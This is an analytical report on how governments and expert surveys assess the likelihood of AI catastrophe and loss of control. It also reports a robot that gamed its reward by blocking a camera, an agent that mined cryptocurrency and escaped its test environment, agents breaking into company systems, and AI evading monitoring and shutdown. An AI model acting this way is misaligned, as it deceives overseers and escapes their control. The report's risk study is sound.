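Evidence about safeguards is especially scarce. Engineers in older industries know from long experience how often a safeguard fails, but many AI safeguards are too new to have a long record of real-world use. Databases of AI incidents are of limited help because many depend on voluntary reports and may favour events that attract publicity. Analysts can ask experts to estimate the missing numbers, but Ziosi and colleagues say researchers have not yet established how well this works for AI.

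The problem is less severe for cyber attacks. The review describes a method in which analysts start with how often an attack succeeds without AI, divide the attack into steps, and use test results to estimate how much AI helps with each step. Researchers have applied this method to nine types of cyber risk. It still requires judgement, because a model that does well in a test may be less useful to a real criminal. But its starting point comes from actual attacks, and loss of control has no equivalent.

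Analysts can also leave out important paths. If the preprint had omitted a seventh threat with a 3% chance, its total would be about three percentage points too low, and nothing in the simulation would reveal the mistake. Ziosi and colleagues add that one risk may involve a family of interacting scenarios, none of them dominant. A diagram with six separate paths may not show how one threat makes another worse.

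Numbers can also give "a false sense of precision". The preprint's 12.8% looks like a measurement, although some of its inputs are little more than guesses. Broad likelihood bands only reduce this problem, because a questionable assumption can still move a scenario by two bands.

The modellers' main reply is that people can correct a guess once it is written down. An official who chooses a single worst-case scenario also has to guess how likely the safeguards are to fail, but may never state that guess. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that explicit starting probabilities give experts something specific to disagree about. Two people arguing over whether an AI catastrophe is plausible may make little progress, but if they actually disagree about how often monitoring fails, they can test that.

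In the invented example, if tests found that monitoring failed 50% of the time instead of 30%, the result would rise from 0.54% to 0.9% with independent safeguards, or from 6% to 10% if the safeguards always failed together. Neither change would move the scenario into another band. Finding out whether the safeguards fail together would matter far more, so researchers should test them as a group, for example by checking whether an AI system that evades monitoring can also keep its access and avoid shutdown.

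This reply is strongest for steps that people can test safely or observe in a near miss, and weaker for the final steps of a catastrophe, where evidence might come too late to use. Officials can still use a model to compare safeguards in that case, but its estimate of the overall likelihood would remain mostly a guess.

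## How governments outside the UK have recorded AI risk

In 2022, the US Congress called for an assessment of the gravest risks to civilisation, including AI, asteroids and supervolcanoes. The analysts gave likelihoods for asteroids and eruptions, which have left millions of years of geological evidence, but not for AI, which has never caused a catastrophe. Officials elsewhere in the US government, in China and in Ireland have also recorded AI risk, usually as part of a problem they already assess.

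### AI beside asteroids and supervolcanoes

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act covers six hazards over the next 30 years: AI, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe pandemics, and rapid climate change. It makes the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responsible for coordinating the assessment of these hazards. Their departments gave the work to a research centre that RAND, an American research organisation, runs for the government. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* announced the result on 31 October 2024.

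*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) summarises what scientists know about the likelihood of each hazard. Its findings are not necessarily the official view of the Department of Homeland Security. The last column of the table below converts its return periods into the chance of at least one event in 30 years, assuming that events arrive at random at a constant rate.

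| Hazard | Likelihood in the assessment | Chance over 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroid about 30 metres across, which could devastate a city | About once in 100 years | 26% |
| Asteroid about 300 metres across, which could devastate a country | About once in 100,000 years | 0.03% |
| Asteroid about 3 kilometres across, which could devastate the world | About once in 10 million years | 0.0003% |
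| Supervolcano eruption | About once in 15,000 years | 0.2% |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | No single figure |
| Global warming of more than 4°C | Under 1% | No return period |
| Severe pandemic | No figure, but human behaviour makes one more likely | No figure |
| AI catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | No figure |

Nuclear war, like AI, lacks a usable estimate of its likelihood. An 80% chance of nuclear war over a century is equivalent to about 8% over five years, so nuclear war could fall anywhere from the lowest to the second-highest likelihood band on the UK's scale. But scientists understand the direct effects of nuclear weapons well, and planners can describe an attack in detail without agreeing on how likely it is. For AI, Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about either likelihood or consequences, and little rigorous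 modelling to take its place.

They decided not to make probabilities the main result for any of the six hazards, partly because evidence was lacking. They considered asking experts for structured estimates, but expected this to work badly for very new or poorly understood risks. They also thought that ranking such different hazards by a single number would be more misleading than informative, because predicting an asteroid's orbit requires completely different kinds of evidence from predicting a government's decision to use nuclear weapons.

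Instead, they describe how each catastrophe could unfold, an approach some researchers call a storyline. In one of their examples, an AI system that advises military commanders wrongly reports that an enemy has launched nuclear missiles. A leader believes the report and orders retaliation. Readers don't need to know how likely this sequence is to see where someone could interrupt it, for instance by requiring confirmation from a separate set of sensors. A storyline resembles one path through an event tree without the probabilities, and it also shows which steps experts do and don't understand.

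### AI as "gas on a fire"

The law lists AI as a separate hazard, but Willis and colleagues mostly treat it as a risk amplifier, "like pouring gas on a fire". They argue that AI differs from the other five hazards because it has no physical effect of its own, as an asteroid or a virus does, and instead acts through other systems and people's decisions.

AI can do this when someone uses it to cause harm, or when it influences an important system in ways that conflict with what people want. The conflict can come from a badly chosen measure of success. In a 2017 experiment, researchers rewarded a robot whenever a person watching through a camera thought its hand had grabbed a ball. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grab to the observer. Similarly, an AI system that manages farmland could clear forests to maximise harvests if its goal left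 out the value of forests.

For nuclear war, Willis and colleagues think AI is much more likely to mislead a human decision-maker than to launch a weapon itself. AI might also encourage a deliberate attack if a government became too confident that its sensors and software could find all of an enemy's missiles. For pandemics, they worry that AI could help people design a dangerous pathogen, but note that an attacker would still need the equipment to make it. Misinformation alone could cause widespread blackouts. An attacker might send fake discount offers that persuade customers to use electricity at the busiest time of day, which could mislead an AI system that forecasts demand.

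These are short descriptions of pathways rather than emergency scenarios. They do not specify how many people lose power, for how long, or what it costs. Willis and colleagues also express likelihood in words. For example, they think AI is about as likely as people to cause a global environmental catastrophe, which "seems high as it is". They give no figure or time period that a reader could challenge.

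Their conclusion about loss of control depends even more on how they interpret missing evidence. They call the chance of AI disempowering humanity over a period such as 100 years "unknowable", but find "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years. They also describe such scenarios as thought exercises, because it is unclear how an extremely capable AI system would cause a catastrophe.

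However, a lack of evidence that something could happen within 30 years does not show that it could not. Willis and colleagues similarly warn elsewhere that low confidence "is not a proxy for low probability". Their judgement also dates from 2024, two years before AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Those incidents were far from a global catastrophe, but they are evidence about some of the early steps towards losing control of AI.

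Willis and colleagues cite several surveys of AI researchers to show what the field believes, not as their own estimate. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome for humanity at 5% in 2016 and 2022, and at 2% in a similar survey in 2019. The question has no end date, so converting 5% into a chance over five or 30 years requires guessing when the danger would arise.

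### No plan for the response

For each hazard, Willis and colleagues list ways to prevent it, interrupt it, limit the damage and recover. Their list for AI includes safer design, human oversight in high-risk fields, monitoring after release, and the ability to return to an earlier version of a system. But they describe response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI because the possible pathways and outcomes are so uncertain.

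AI is the only one of the six hazards with no response measures. Even for supervolcanoes, which nobody knows how to prevent, the team suggests warnings and large-scale evacuations. A supervolcano can be easier to plan for than AI, even if it is much less likely to erupt than AI is to cause a disaster, because geologists know what ash and hot gas do to the surrounding area.

This omission fits poorly with the amplifier approach, which would let officials reuse much of the existing plan for whichever hazard AI made worse. The team's own suggestion to return to an earlier version could also be the start of a plan to stop the AI system itself.

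Willis and colleagues advise governments to write plans for catastrophic risks once there is adequate evidence, to fund research where there is not, and to adapt plans to uncertainties that research cannot resolve. For AI, officials could easily follow only the first recommendation and wait for evidence that might not appear until an emergency has begun.

### What US agencies left out of their sector assessments

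The US government has also assessed AI one industry at a time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required federal agencies to evaluate AI's risks to critical infrastructure, such as water, energy and banking. Nine agencies submitted 17 assessments to the Department of Homeland Security by January 2024. Sixteen covered whole sectors, and the other covered election systems.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed all 17 in *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2024). Its auditors looked for six activities that they considered the foundation of a risk assessment:

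| Activity | Assessments that did it fully | What was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describe the method | 15 of 17 | Two gave incomplete descriptions |
| Identify how the sector uses AI | 17 of 17 | Nothing |
| Identify potential risks | 0 of 17 | Sixteen did so partly and one not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 of 17 | A measure that combined likelihood and impact |
| Identify ways to reduce risks | 16 of 17 | One did not address this |
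| Match these measures to specific risks | 0 of 17 | Seven did so partly and ten not at all |

None of the 17 assessments identified risks fully, and the main gap was likelihood. Most of the agencies described threats, weaknesses and possible harm, but only one assessment included how likely a risk was, and it was incomplete in another respect. The agencies had therefore written much of the description that a scenario needs, but not the estimate of likelihood required to compare it with other risks.

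GAO also defines likelihood differently from the UK register, as the probability that a given threat can exploit a given weakness. British officials instead estimate the chance that a whole scenario occurs within two or five years. An attacker who would almost certainly succeed might never try, so an agency that supplied the missing likelihood estimates using GAO's definition would still need to estimate how often someone attempts the attack before it could use the UK's grid.

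Suppose a water agency worries about two AI faults. One could cut off a city's water and cost $500 million, and the other could send out thousands of wrong bills and cost $5 million. If the agency knows the impact of each fault but not its likelihood, the first looks 100 times more serious. But if the first has a 0.1% chance of happening in a year and the second a 30% chance, their expected annual costs are $0.5 million and $1.5 million. The agency might still spend more on protecting the water supply, because a week without water could kill people, but it would know that the billing fault has the higher expected cost.

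GAO also found that agencies had difficulty matching safeguards to risks, partly because they had not evaluated the level of risk. One agency wrote that there were several strategies for keeping a network reliable but did not name them.

### Why the numbers were missing

Agencies gave GAO several reasons: they had only 90 days to complete the work, AI and its uses were changing quickly, and there was little historical data on either the uses or the risks. Officials at Homeland Security's cyber security agency warned that the lack of data might continue.

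The department had also left likelihood out of its guidance. Most agencies followed a template that did not require them to estimate how likely a risk was, combine likelihood with impact, or match safeguards to risks. It is therefore unclear how many agencies tried and failed to estimate likelihood, and how many never tried. Only one assessment included likelihood, which shows that an agency could at least attempt an estimate within 90 days. GAO did not name the sector because the assessments may contain sensitive information, so outsiders cannot judge how good the estimate was.

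A missing field in a template gives other governments no reason to leave AI off a risk grid. The case for leaving it off would be stronger if the agencies had attempted estimates and found them worthless. The complaint about historical data is more serious, and a better template would not resolve it.

The department improved the template in August 2024, requiring agencies to describe specific threats and consequences, link safeguards to particular uses of AI, and consider quantitative measures such as percentages or rankings. But the auditors found that the template still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. A further framework in November addressed impact but not likelihood.

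GAO recommended that the department fix the remaining gaps quickly, and the department agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. In March 2025 the government paused the infrastructure policy behind the work to review federal preparedness. As of February 2026, the department expected to finish on 31 March 2027. That is more than three years after agencies submitted their first assessments, and AI will have changed far more in that time than the infrastructure it affects.

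The sector approach has some advantages over a single national entry. A water engineer, for example, knows which valves an AI system can control and what happens if they close at the wrong time. The department's guidance also asked agencies to consider attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install those systems, including unintended behaviour that harms infrastructure. An AI agent that ignored its operators could fit the last category.

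But assessing each sector alone can miss failures with a common cause, as can the UK's separate scoring. Homeland Security analysed patterns across the sectors and used the results to write safety guidelines in April 2024. That analysis could identify a shared weakness, but it did not include likelihoods, so it could not show how often several sectors might fail together.

### China's emergency plan

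China has placed AI closer to emergency planning. On 25 February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a new national emergency response plan to replace the arrangements in use since 2005. According to *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, from the state news agency Xinhua, the plan defines an emergency as a sudden event that causes or could cause serious harm to society and requires an emergency response. The definition covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to social order.

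An AI system that suddenly disabled hospitals would meet this definition, while a gradual loss of jobs would not. The plan's list of accidents includes cyber security, data security and information security incidents, as well as industrial and nuclear accidents. It does not name AI, but the list is not exhaustive, and an AI failure could fall under one of the digital categories.

Three days later, China's top leaders discussed AI at a Politburo study session on national security. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, reports that the leaders placed AI risks under "public security", together with disaster prevention, food and drug safety, and cyber security. They called for "preemptive prevention" in all these fields. The newsletter treats the session and the emergency plan as signs that AI safety had become more important in national security and emergency planning.

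This is the clearest example here of leaders listing AI risk beside ordinary national hazards. It differs from the UK's decision to class AI as a chronic risk, because food poisoning and industrial accidents need emergency services as well as long-term policy. But putting AI in this category does not provide a scenario for an AI emergency or establish how likely one is. Unlike a scored risk assessment, a response plan is mainly meant to organise who acts when something goes wrong.

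The Chinese plan makes local authorities mainly responsible for emergencies in their area, while central leaders deal with the most serious ones. This works well for a flood, which has an obvious location, but an AI incident spread across several provinces might look like a series of minor local failures, and central leaders might be slow to take charge.

Under the plan's general principles, officials should also use "bottom-line thinking" and "extreme-case thinking" (底线思维 and 极限思维). The second seems to involve considering possibilities that the UK would exclude as highly unlikely extremes. However, the principle sets no threshold, so officials could differ widely on which cases are too extreme to consider.

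### Ireland's assessment of its own AI systems

A government AI risk assessment may cover a much narrower subject than AI as a national hazard. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre wrote its *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) to help public bodies use AI safely. The document supports wider use of AI in government and examines the cyber risks that come with it, such as leaked personal data, corrupted training data and software agents with too many permissions.

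A department that banned all use of AI would avoid many of the risks in the Irish document, because it would have no AI system for an attacker to corrupt. It would still be vulnerable to criminals who use AI to break into its ordinary computers, and to the failure of a power company's AI system. An assessment of AI as a national hazard has to include these outside dangers.

NCSC-IE nevertheless wrote five scenarios, one for each stage in the life of an AI system, from design to retirement. Many larger assessments include no such scenarios. In one, a criminal takes control of AI agents that process tax returns, and the agents approve fraudulent refunds on a large scale. In another, spies alter a water-monitoring system that its owner is about to replace. The system then reports that contaminated water is safe, and the public health risk goes unnoticed.

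None of the scenarios includes a likelihood or impact score. The water scenario also leaves out how many people drink the water and how long the false readings continue. Its main use is to remind engineers that old systems need protection until someone switches them off.

The scenarios also leave out AI agents that exceed their instructions without outside interference. People deliberately cause the incident in every scenario but one, in which consultants choose a biased model for a diplomatic project. Yet one of NCSC-IE's case studies describes a 2025 incident in which an AI agent started mining cryptocurrency without permission and got out of its restricted test environment. Officials could have based a sixth scenario on this incident, in which nobody attacks the system and its operators have to stop it themselves.

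NCSC-IE used interviews and a small survey to assess current practice. It contacted 77 people and received 12 replies, from eight departments and four agencies. Of the 12 respondents, 11 (more than 90%) were concerned about staff using AI tools without approval. The survey measured their level of concern, not how often harm occurs.

NCSC-IE notes that Ireland's National Cyber Risk Assessment identified evolving technology, "specifically AI", as a systemic risk. This is closer to a national hazard entry than the public-sector scenarios are, although it places AI within cyber security.

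Most of the assessments in this small sample consider AI through its effects on risks and systems that governments already worry about. Willis and colleagues do this for nuclear war and pandemics, US agencies for each infrastructure sector, and Ireland for cyber security. China's Politburo is the exception, because it named AI risk as a public security concern alongside others. The sample covers only three countries. The European Union, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Norway, Canada and New Zealand also assess large-scale risks, and any of them may treat AI differently.

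## What experts said when asked to score AI on national risk scales

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting specialists' judgements of probability or severity where data are missing. Willis and colleagues doubted that it would work for something as new as AI, but other researchers have used it.

Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that campaigns for AI regulation, asked 64 experts to score five AI threats using the UK's method, and published the results in *Horizon 2* (2025). Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American national security professionals for the Institute for Security and Technology.

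Each survey has a question about losing control of AI, or something close to it, but the questions are very different:

| | Australian stress test | Delphi study of 24 risks | US security survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event | Loss of control of an AI system harms Australia | AI with goals that conflict with people's causes a catastrophe | AI operates outside human control |
| Smallest harm that counts | More than 9 deaths or A$20 million | More than 1 million deaths, US$100 billion, or similar damage to society | None |
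| Period | 5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Who answered | 64 experts in AI, policy, security and law | Those of the 272 experts who knew the subject | 111 people, most with US government experience |

### The Australian stress test

Good Ancestors published its survey, the Australian AI Legislation Stress Test, in August 2025. In *Horizon 2*, a submission to a government consultation, the charity lists the panel's fields of expertise but does not explain how it recruited the panel. Campaigners at Australians for AI Safety announced the results in a press release, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), and presented them as new evidence for a government that was divided over whether to regulate AI.

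For each threat, the experts judged whether the government's current measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause "moderate" or greater harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm could be if it occurred. Moderate harm meant more than nine deaths, more than 18 casualties, or more than A$20 million in economic cost.

| Threat | Meaning | Experts who put moderate harm at 55% or more | Experts who expected at least 41 deaths or A$200 million if it occurred | Experts who called current measures inadequate |
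| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unreliable agent actions | An AI agent makes mistakes or invents results while doing its job | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | An agent skilfully pursues a goal nobody gave it | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Open-weight misuse | People remove the safeguards from a model that anyone can download | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | AI helps more people hack computers or build weapons | 33% | 77% | 84% |
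| Loss of control | An AI escapes its developer's control, for example by copying or improving itself | 18% | 74% | 93% |

The experts rated loss of control as the least likely risk but the most severe. Its median severity was "catastrophic", which on this scale means over 1,000 deaths, over 2,000 casualties or more than A$20 billion in damage. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025), the survey team's summary of the panel's estimates, puts the likelihood of loss of control at 10–20% over five years. It ranks access to dangerous capabilities as the top priority, with a likelihood of 40–50% and an impact of 201–1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion a year.

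The experts scored harm over a year, whereas the UK register scores single emergencies. If thousands of small businesses each lost a little money to faulty AI agents, the total could pass A$20 million (less than A$1 per person in Australia) without any single event that needed an emergency response. The 71% figure for unreliable agents may therefore partly reflect a chronic problem.

### Is loss of control as serious as a pandemic?

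Australia has no national risk assessment, so the authors compared their results with the UK's assessment. They concluded that losing control of AI is comparable to a pandemic "in likelihood and consequence". The scores look similar, since a likelihood of 10–20% falls within the pandemic's 5–25% band and over 1,000 deaths receives the UK's top impact score.

However, the 10–20% is the chance of moderate or greater harm, and the experts judged severity separately. Multiplying two terms gives the chance of a catastrophe:

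P(catastrophe) = P(moderate or greater harm) × P(catastrophe, given moderate or greater harm)

The survey did not collect estimates of the last term. If the first term were 15% and half of such incidents became catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophe would be 7.5%, in the same band as the pandemic. If one in ten did, it would be 1.5%, one band lower. At 15%, the comparison holds only if at least a third of the incidents that kill more than nine people or cost A$20 million become catastrophes.

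The median severity cannot fill this gap, because it reflects the 54% of experts who chose "catastrophic", not the share of incidents that would be catastrophic. Experts who thought most incidents would be small might still have chosen the top category, because the question was about "potential" severity. The majority was also narrow. If about three of those experts had chosen a lower category, the median would have dropped.

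A pandemic would look far more likely under the Australian question. The chance that an infectious disease will kill more than nine people in the UK within five years is almost 100%, since influenza does so every winter. The register's 5–25% is the chance of a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill.

The category names could also mislead a British reader. Good Ancestors' "moderate" starts at about the same number of deaths as the UK's "limited", and its "significant" covers the same range as the UK's "moderate". Someone who compared only the names would place the Australian threshold one level too high.

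The paper also claims that all five AI threats exceed traditional risks such as terrorist attacks on public transport. This comparison has the same weakness, and for deliberate misuse the time periods also differ, because the UK judges malicious risks over two years instead of five. The survey does support the narrower conclusion that this panel thought an AI incident large enough to need an emergency response was a realistic prospect in Australia, and that most of its members thought loss of control could be disastrous.

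### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues, from the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. The study ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 participants completed all three. Participants came from 37 countries and rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

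For each risk, participants distributed 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. This clearly improves on the Australian design because an expert can give 60 points to minor harm and 5 to catastrophe instead of choosing one severity for every possible incident. Participants did this once assuming that governments and companies add no new AI safeguards, and again assuming that governments and companies take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures.

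The table shows the average probability of a catastrophe by 2030 for five of the risks. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| AI with goals that conflict with people's | About 17% | 9% |
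| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without new safeguards. With pragmatic measures, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The experts expected safeguards to help considerably, but the safeguards they imagined may have been very different from one another's. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of these measures short to avoid anchoring people on a particular figure, such as a share of GDP.

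These numbers are hard to transfer to a national register. Competition between developers is a cause of emergencies rather than an event that could happen on a given day. British officials would probably class three of the five risks that stayed above 10% with safeguards as chronic: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

The definition of catastrophe also covers outcomes as different as a cyber attack that costs US$100 billion but kills nobody and a pandemic that kills a million people. Dividing the cost threshold by the death threshold gives US$100,000 per death, compared with at least £10 million for the UK's top category (over 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds). Much of the 21% for weapons and cyber attacks could therefore come from expensive attacks with few victims, so it is not a 21% chance of a million deaths.

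The figures also do not show the chance of at least one catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But the categories overlap, and a single AI-designed bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If one event would fall under most of the categories, the chance of at least one could be little higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

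### The survey of national security professionals

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations through professional networks and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, and this group had a median of ten years' experience. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, and respondents received US$150.

The median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with clusters at both ends, so the median can give a false impression of agreement.

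Part of the disagreement may come from the wording, since "outside human control" is as vague as the official descriptions of loss of control. Six days after the survey closed, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. If the phrase is read loosely enough to include that break-in, the event respondents were forecasting had already happened by the end of July.

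The same people were more cautious about predicting extreme harm. Only 26% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years below 1%.

The survey also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that most respondents believe the risk already exceeds their own limit, but their data do not support this. Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions. About 25 of them placed the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine placed both in the same range, and 22 placed the risk in a lower range. Even if the nine are counted as believing the risk exceeds their limit, the total is 34 people, or 31% of all respondents.

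### Similar numbers for different events

At first sight, the surveys' estimates seem consistent. If the risk is constant, a 33% chance over ten years is about 18% over five, similar to the Australian panel's 10–20% and the Delphi panel's estimate of about 17% for AI with conflicting goals.

But these estimates ought to differ. An event that requires no harm should be more likely than one that kills at least ten people, which should be much more likely than one that kills a million. The Delphi question covers the whole world and the Australian one covers only one country, which explains some of the similarity, and the financial threshold may explain more. Even so, it is hard to treat the similar estimates as independent confirmation. Many experts may have been expressing a general level of concern, which changes less than it should when the harm is 100,000 times larger.

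The panels are not fully separate either. Greg Sadler, who led the Australian survey, and Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the American one, are listed as authors on the Delphi paper, and many of its authors also took part as experts.

### Who answers and how the form affects them

People who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks and to complete a survey about them. Saeri and colleagues could track responses for two of their four recruitment channels, where 163 of 826 invited experts (20%) completed the survey. If, for example, those who replied put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% on average and the rest would have said 5%, the average for everyone invited would be 8%. Nobody knows what the rest would have said, and they may simply have been busy. Confidence intervals do not include this kind of error because they show only how much the average might vary with a different sample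 of similar people.

Letting experts rate only their own subjects has a similar drawback. Specialists in AI-designed weapons know most about the technical obstacles, but they may have chosen that field because the danger alarmed them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than do superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. Nobody yet knows which group is right about AI.

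The answer format can also influence the result. Someone with no idea how to divide 100 points among five levels might give each of them 20, and so report a 20% chance of catastrophe without meaning to. The Delphi experts did not simply do this, because an even split would give an average severity of 3 and their highest ratings were about 3.5. But the format may still have pulled uncertain experts towards 20%. It also handles very small chances poorly, since anyone who uses whole points cannot give a probability between zero and 1%, and the two lowest bands of the UK register lie entirely in that range.

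Repeated rounds let experts correct misunderstandings of definitions and learn from others' reasons about safeguards they had overlooked. But participants also see how the group voted, and their earlier answers are already filled in, so they may move towards the average or leave a weak first guess unchanged.

Many people find this kind of question hard. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents for early, middle and late estimates of when AI would match human intelligence and when it would surpass it. Nineteen gave dates in an impossible order, such as a late estimate that came before their middle one. Two of them had apparently swapped the labels. A short training exercise before the survey might have prevented some of these errors.

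### What anyone can check

An expert who gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 20% chance will not have been wrong if none happens, because the forecast also gave an 80% chance of that. Researchers usually test forecasters on many separate events, to see whether those they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. The Delphi study covers 24 risks, but many share causes and none has a long record of catastrophes.

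Forecasts of smaller harms are easier to check. Delphi participants also gave probabilities for "substantial" harm, which begins at one casualty or US$1 million, and incidents of that size are common enough to count. The Australian threshold is also low enough for forecasts to be checked, if someone in Australia records AI incidents and their costs. Experts who forecast these harms accurately would deserve more trust on the next level of harm, though accuracy about fraud and software failures is weak evidence of accuracy about a million deaths.

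Saeri and colleagues also cite forecasting tournaments, which estimated a 0.01–0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. These estimates are not closely comparable because the tournaments counted only events that killed about 800 million people. That much higher threshold partly explains the gap between the figures.

Public use of these estimates tends to leave out such details. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026), the Delphi paper's corresponding author, compared expert forecasts with aviation safety standards and likened the danger from AI to five Dreamliner airliners crashing every day. The comparison makes the scale of the claim easy to grasp, but aviation regulators can count crashes, whereas the AI figure is a judgement about disasters that have not happened.

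### Why use these judgements at all?

The best reason to consult experts about AI is that governments already rely on judgement for other risks, such as terrorist attacks. If UK officials refused to consult them because the evidence was too thin, they would still have to decide whether to include AI in the risk register, and would rely on the opinions of whoever took part in the decision.

The estimates may also be good enough for a rough decision even if they are badly inflated. If the true chance of a catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons and cyber attacks were a tenth of the Delphi figure, it would be about 2%, still in the UK scale's 1–5% band. Officials would plan for a catastrophic risk of that size. But estimates that might be ten times too high can't settle finer questions, such as whether AI is more dangerous than a pandemic. They also can't rank the leading AI risks, whose confidence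 intervals overlap heavily.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* goes further and argues that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require measures to reduce it. That standard is reasonable for a factory or an aircraft, which a regulator can close or ground. A national register, by contrast, already lists a catastrophic pandemic at 5–25%, and the usual response to a high score is to prepare for the event.

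Disagreement can be useful too. Officials who see a spread of 15–75% know to show a long uncertainty line on the grid, and to find out whether experts disagree about the technology or just about what "outside human control" means. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that the beliefs of national security professionals matter even when they are mistaken, because these professionals write the threat assessments and would be among the first to act on a warning.

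A government could get much better answers by changing the questions. It could describe one specific AI emergency and ask how likely it is within the register's own period, then ask separately for the chance of more than 1,000 deaths. It could recruit superforecasters and sceptics alongside AI specialists, and begin with practice questions that have known answers. Most usefully, it could ask the same panel to score a pandemic and a national blackout. If the panel's figures for these were far above the register's, officials would have a rough measure of how much to discount the panel's figure for AI.

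## Where to draw the line of plausibility without a historical record

People who disagree about how governments should record AI risk also disagree about the plausibility cutoff. Officials who treat AI as a chronic risk hardly need one, because they welcome improbable ideas in their exercises. Under the amplifier approach, the owners of existing scenarios decide how bad an AI-assisted cyber attack or epidemic could plausibly be. Anyone who wants a separate AI scenario has to set a cutoff for AI itself. Modellers can estimate probabilities first, but they still have to decide which outcomes are too remote to prepare for.

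Pandemic planners can set the plausibility cutoff by looking at how bad past outbreaks were. AI has no comparable record, so people have to agree on what would make a scenario implausible before they can argue about whether a particular scenario qualifies.

### Three tests of plausibility

A scenario can be ruled out as implausible by any of three tests. A probability floor excludes scenarios less likely than a chosen figure. A causal test excludes scenarios for which nobody can describe a believable sequence of steps. A planning test excludes scenarios that would not help anyone prepare.

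People have applied all three to AI, usually without naming them. The government scientists who called an existential threat from AI "highly unlikely" in 2023 were judging its probability. Willis and colleagues raised a causal objection when they called such scenarios thought exercises. Jarvis came closer to a planning test when he told Parliament in February 2026 that officials review the register to keep the "most appropriate" scenarios for emergency preparedness. Evidence that answers one of these objections may not answer the others. For example, a test of a dangerous AI capability can help explain how an event might happen, but it does not show how likely the event is or whether a plan would work.

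The UK's risk register includes scenarios so unlikely that any minimum probability would have to be very low. The Record, a cyber security news site, reported that the 2023 register included five catastrophic scenarios, and that officials gave two of them, a civil nuclear accident and a release of radiation from an overseas nuclear site, a less than 0.2% chance of occurring within five years. That is less than once in 2,500 years. In the Cabinet Office's *Civil nuclear accident*, the entry for the first of these, officials set out a scenario even though they call such an event "very low likelihood" and note that only a small number of accidents have occurred worldwide since 1956.

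These entries seem to conflict with the official definition of a reasonable worst case, which leaves out "highly unlikely extremes", unless the definition refers to extreme versions of a risk and not to unlikely risks. On this reading, officials assume that a nuclear accident or a pandemic has happened, then leave out the versions that would be extremely unlikely even then. The UK government, for example, plans for a total failure of the electricity network, though it describes one as "highly unlikely" in its 2026 guide.

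The difference affects which scenarios are included. At the rate of the past century, the chance of a pandemic within five years is about 18%. A pandemic so severe that only one in 50 would match it therefore has a 0.36% chance (18% × 2%). A fixed floor of 0.3% would include this extreme pandemic and exclude the ordinary nuclear accident. Judging each scenario against others of its kind could exclude the pandemic and include the accident, but this requires knowing the range of outcomes, and there have been almost no serious AI failures to compare.

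A causal test is easier to apply to something new. In 2023, officials gave a failure of the national electricity system a 1–5% chance. They acknowledged that Great Britain had never had a nationwide loss of power, but pointed to similar events in other countries. Engineers also understand how one failure in a grid can cause the next. An event can therefore enter the register without a domestic precedent if people can explain how it would happen.

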